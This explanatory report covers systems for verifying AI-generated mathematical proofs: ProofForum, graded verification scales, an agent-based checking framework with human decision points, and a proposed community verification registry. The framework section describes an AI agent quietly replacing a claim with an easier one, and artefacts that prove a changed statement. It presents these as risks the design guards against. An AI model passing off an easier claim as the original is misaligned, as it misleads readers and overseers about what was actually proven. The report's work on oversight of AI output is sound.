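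A registry can also hold finished results. According to *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026), Palomar records and checks mathematics that people have verified in Lean. Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, built ProofForum for proofs that AI systems have written in ordinary mathematical language, which a registry like Palomar leaves out.

ProofForum is meant to work like GitHub, the site where programmers share and correct code. Someone posts an AI-generated proof, and others can point out a gap, repair it, find the theorem in an old paper, simplify the argument or certify that it seems correct. Trombetti wants the site to show separately who generated a proof, who checked it and who made it readable, because these can be three different people. A public record of attempts could also stop several groups from paying for the same computation.

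Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open problems in group theory, without checking every detail. He calls this partly the point of the experiment. It also shows the main weakness of the design, which is that a proof takes minutes to post but may take days to check. ProofForum makes it less likely that a completed check will be wasted, but it doesn't give anyone more time for checking, and a proof that interests nobody will probably stay unread.

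### Saying how far a result has been checked

Readers of a paper or a forum post need to know what "verified" covers. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose a scale for this, based on AI-assisted work in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. It grades the reasoning in a proof:

| Level | Who or what has checked the complete argument |
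|---|---|
| A-0 | Nobody, and no proof assistant |
| A-1 | The authors, or qualified collaborators who helped to develop it |
| A-2 | A qualified expert who had no part in producing it |
| A-3 | A proof assistant, such as Lean |

A second scale covers computations the proof depends on. N-0 means there are none. N-1 is ordinary numerical evidence, such as a simulation or a plot, and N-2 is a rigorous certificate, like a calculation in exact fractions. N-3 means someone has independently repeated the certified calculation, or a proof assistant has checked both the calculation and its connection to the theorem.

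There are two scales because a strong computation can distract from a weak argument. Suppose a paper claims that no error-correcting code of a certain kind can beat a given speed. The argument reduces this claim to 5,000 inequalities, and a program confirms each one in exact arithmetic. Even if another team reproduces the calculation, the theorem is still provisional until someone checks that the inequalities imply it. Tian and Narayanan grade the whole result by its weakest essential part.

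They also show that accepting responsibility for a paper is different from checking it. In August OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its ten results. Those results had Lean proofs, which puts them at A-3. An unformalised result with the same promise would stay at A-0 unless someone had gone through the whole argument.

A-3 is not always better than A-2, since an expert who reads a proof will often notice a bad definition that Lean accepts. Kallel and El Louadi's own scale is useful here because it divides A-3 into four levels. At the lowest, the only check is that a kernel has accepted the proof. At the second, the producer has also put the statements in separate files for others to audit, as OpenAI did in August. At the third, a named expert has audited them. At the highest, someone has published an argument that the formal statement matches the original question.

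Tian and Narayanan think nobody should publish a claimed theorem below A-1 except in unusual circumstances. This seems to contradict AGMAI's advice to release results quickly, since AGMAI had in mind papers that nobody understands. The two positions are compatible if a company can post an A-0 result in a public repository, labeled A-0, and a journal waits until the result reaches at least A-1.

### A framework that keeps four decisions for a person

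A label records checks that someone has already done. Eigner and colleagues designed a procedure for doing such checks, in which AI agents do most of the work and a person makes four decisions, H1 to H4. They tried the first part of the procedure on two claims. One was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The other was the earlier example, that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ is 0.37, which is true only if the figure is rounded.

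At H1, the person states the claims, what would count as success, and any interpretation that the software must not choose. The system then freezes the list, so that an agent can't quietly replace a claim with an easier one, and looks for ambiguities. A published default rule settled whether the natural numbers include 0, since the first claim holds either way (0³ − 0 = 0, which is divisible by 6). Another claim depends on what "0.37" means, so the system tested two versions of it.

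Each tool has to work from the frozen sentence rather than from another tool's code, so that one misreading doesn't spread to all of them. The tools should also have different grounds for trust, such as formal proof in Lean and exact algebra in the Wolfram Language. Lean and the Wolfram Language both proved the first claim. MATLAB's direct test failed, so its code used n = 6k + r, where r is the remainder from 0 to 5. Then n³ − n differs from r³ − r by a multiple of 6, and the six values of r³ − r are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6.

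That argument covers every n, but MATLAB had checked only the calculation for each remainder. The reduction to six cases was in a comment the agent had written in the code. The system caught this because it translates every artefact literally back into a sentence and compares it with the claim. It marked the translation of the MATLAB code as a partial match. All three tools together took about a minute and a half.

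At H2, the person reviews the interpretations and the partial matches. Here they would have to decide whether 0.37 was rounded or exact. If it was rounded, the claim has a proof, but if it was exact, the paper should print 1/e instead.

The next stage is the fidelity audit, which asks whether each check addressed the claim as the author stated it. The auditor may be another AI agent, but it sees only the frozen claims, the original text and the final artefacts. Whoever built the artefacts may have explained convincingly why they are right, and the auditor shouldn't see that explanation. The audit has nine steps:

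1. Take the frozen claims.
2. Extract the claims from the original text again.
3. Work out which artefact checks which claim, and how.
4. Run mechanical checks, for example for `sorry` in Lean, loose tolerances in a numerical program or missing rows in a dataset.
5. Translate each artefact literally into ordinary language.
6. Change one condition or number at a time and rerun the check.
7. Compare the result of step 3 with the builders' own account.
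8. Record every mismatch.
9. Propose a verdict for each claim.

The sixth step helps find checks that don't test anything. In the first claim, for example, the auditor could change 6 to 12. The new claim is false, because 2³ − 2 = 6, so the check should fail. If it still passes, its result doesn't depend on that number.

A mismatch is critical if the statement has changed or if a report of success would be false. It is major if a quantity differs or a claim was not checked, and minor if only the notation differs and nobody has yet proved the two forms equivalent. The extra derivative in the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes lemma would be at least major. A critical mismatch stops the audit until the person makes the third decision, H3, which is whether to try again, accept and label the difference, approve a new version of the claim, or give up and list the gaps.

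The possible verdicts, from worst to best, are "statement changed", "undecided", "not proven", "proof changed" and "faithful". If more than one applies, the worst counts. A valid proof of the wrong statement ranks below a failed attempt at the right one because readers may think the valid proof has answered their question, whereas they know that a failed attempt hasn't.

At H4, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper. They also confirm a report on the collaboration, which quotes the moments when a person or the AI changed the direction of the work. The report doesn't give a percentage for the AI's share, because there is no sensible way to add up a corrected idea and a thousand lines of code.

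Eigner and colleagues ran only the tool stage on their two claims, not the audit or the report, so nobody knows how many real mismatches the framework would catch. One AI model also wrote the code for all three tools and translated that code back into sentences. If the model misreads a claim the same way all three times, the record will show no problem, just as AI checkers that share errors can miss the same mistake. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on a sample of claims with a different model or a human reader.

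The framework is meant to save expert time by directing people to the doubtful cases. Suppose it flags 100 of the 500 claims in the earlier example for a full 20-hour audit, and an expert needs one hour for each of the others. The total falls from 10,000 hours to 2,400, but the experts have only 1,000 hours.

### The Community Verification Layer

Some of the missing hours may already exist. A researcher checks a lemma before citing it, a student runs the code from a paper, and a reading group notices an unfair comparison, but hardly anyone else finds out. Zong and Zhang propose a Community Verification Layer, a shared system that would record this work and attach it to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper. The record would also include the person's confidence, any conflicts of interest and any use of AI. It would put each check on one of eight levels:

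| Level | What the person did | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Relevance note | Looked at the topic | The work matters to a certain audience |
| 1. Comprehension | Worked out the claims, assumptions and limits | This is what the paper argues |
| 2. Claim check | Checked one step, citation or figure | That one part holds up, or doesn't |
| 3. Technical audit | Examined much of the proof, method or statistics | These parts hold up, or don't, under stated conditions |
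| 4. Execution | Ran the code or inspected the data | The files produce the reported output, or don't |
| 5. Reproduction | Repeated the analysis with much the same data and procedure | Others can obtain the result, or can't |
| 6. Replication | Gathered new evidence | The finding holds elsewhere, or doesn't |
| 7. Use | Built on the result successfully | The result worked in that setting |

The levels keep fifty people who skimmed a paper from outweighing one who audited the proof, but they rank the strength of evidence better in some fields than in others. For example, compiling a Lean proof and running it through several kernels would be level 4, the same as rerunning a script that may contain the wrong analysis. Zong and Zhang accept that one set of levels can't suit every science and would let each field define its own standards of evidence.

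Contributors would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. They could revise it later, but the system would keep both versions. Otherwise, one early and confident review might influence the next ten, and readers would mistake the result for eleven independent opinions. Zong and Zhang describe the rule as a precaution because the experiments they cite come from other settings, such as online ratings. Contributors would prove their identity privately and could then use a pseudonym in public, which should make it easier for a junior researcher to criticise a senior one.

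The layer would also suggest what each person should check next. Zong and Zhang give a formula for the priority of a task:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) / expected cost

Fit is how well the task suits the person, and value is how much depends on whether the claim is true. Independence is lower for someone who shares a laboratory, a model or code with the producer. Marginal gain is what a check of this depth would add to the existing evidence.

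Suppose a number theorist has time for one of two tasks. The first is to audit the formal statement of a famous theorem, which one expert has already read. The second is to check an unformalised lemma that nobody has checked, although two other papers depend on it. These invented numbers use a scale from 0 to 1 for everything except the cost:

| | Famous theorem | Unchecked lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.9 | 0.6 |
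| Uncertainty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Neglectedness | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Independence | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Marginal gain | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Expected cost | 20 hours | 12 hours |
| Priority | 0.00108 | 0.00432 |

The lemma gets four times the priority of the theorem, although the theorem matters more and suits the number theorist better. If the number theorist worked closely with the people who produced the lemma, independence might fall to 0.1. The lemma's priority would then be 0.00054, half the theorem's, and the system should offer the lemma to someone else.

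Most of these numbers would be guesses, and because the formula multiplies them, one bad guess can reverse the order. Uncertainty and neglectedness also overlap, since a claim nobody has examined is usually uncertain for that reason. Zong and Zhang call the formula illustrative and want pilot projects to test whether it predicts which checks prove useful.

### Which of these structures exist?

Several of them are already in use, but the two most complete designs are still partly or wholly on paper.

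| Structure | Gap it is meant to close | Who does the work | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGMAI's recommendations | Producers keep back details that checkers need | AI companies | Published and voluntary; OpenAI followed some of them |
| Registries of formal statements | Nobody vets a statement until a proof depends on it | People who know both the field and Lean | In use |
| ProofForum | Checks of informal AI proofs are scattered or lost | Volunteers | Online |
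| Levels A-0 to A-3 | "Verified" can mean almost anything | Authors | Proposal, with trial classifications of recent papers |
| Named reviewers for formal statements | The job belongs to nobody | Experts, with credit and if possible pay | Proposal |
| Eigner and colleagues' framework | The artefact may not match the claim | AI agents, with four human decisions | Working tools for mathematics; the statistical tools, audit and report lack published tests |
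| Community Verification Layer | Checks stay private and miss neglected work | Researchers, under a consortium | Proposal |

### Objections to organised checking

A public checking system could make bad work look respectable. Someone could post a thousand worthless proofs on a site with "verification" in its name, and Zong and Zhang concede that even the label "unverified" might give the proofs some standing. They propose admitting papers to the records easily but rationing expert attention, and displaying "no qualified evaluation recorded" until a qualified person has evaluated the paper. Their formula could still be a problem, because a worthless paper that nobody has read scores high on uncertainty and neglectedness. Only a low score for value keeps it away from the experts, so the paper's author must not set that score.

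Another objection is that reviewers work unpaid while AI companies get the publicity. At $100 an hour, a 20-hour audit would cost $2,000, roughly what OpenAI reported spending on computing for each problem in August. A company that can spend $1 million generating 500 claims could presumably spend another $1 million checking them. But the 20 experts in the example would each have to work 500 hours, about a quarter of a normal working year, which they would otherwise spend proving theorems themselves. Reviewers may also hesitate to disappoint a company that pays them directly. AGMAI therefore wants existing nonprofits to decide who receives the companies' money for work on understanding AI-generated results, and audits could be funded the same way.

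The Association for Human Mathematics would rather have mathematicians stop working with OpenAI altogether. If enough of them did, the company might change its behaviour. If it kept publishing at the same rate, though, fewer people would be willing to check its claims.

Producers also have much control over what gets checked. OpenAI chose the problems for its October release and decided which proofs to formalise first. AGMAI wants companies to disclose how they chose their problems and how many comparable ones they failed to solve, which would help readers judge how selective each company was. Outsiders could also draw a random sample of the published results. In the example with 500 claims, 40 audits would take 800 of the experts' 1,000 hours. If all 40 claims were sound, the experts could be about 95% confident that no more than about 7% of the 500 were faulty. Checking the claims that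 rank highest in Zong and Zhang's formula would probably find more errors for the same effort, but it wouldn't give a fair estimate of the error rate, because the formula is designed to pick doubtful claims.

Nobody outside the company can rerun an unreleased model, so claims about what the model can do are hard to test. AGMAI warns that research on private models could create a "two-tier system" in which companies get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly. Until then, mathematicians can give the model problems whose solutions they haven't published, as in the first batch of First Proof. Experts can grade the answers without access to the model, but they still have to take the company's word for how many attempts the model made and how much staff helped it.
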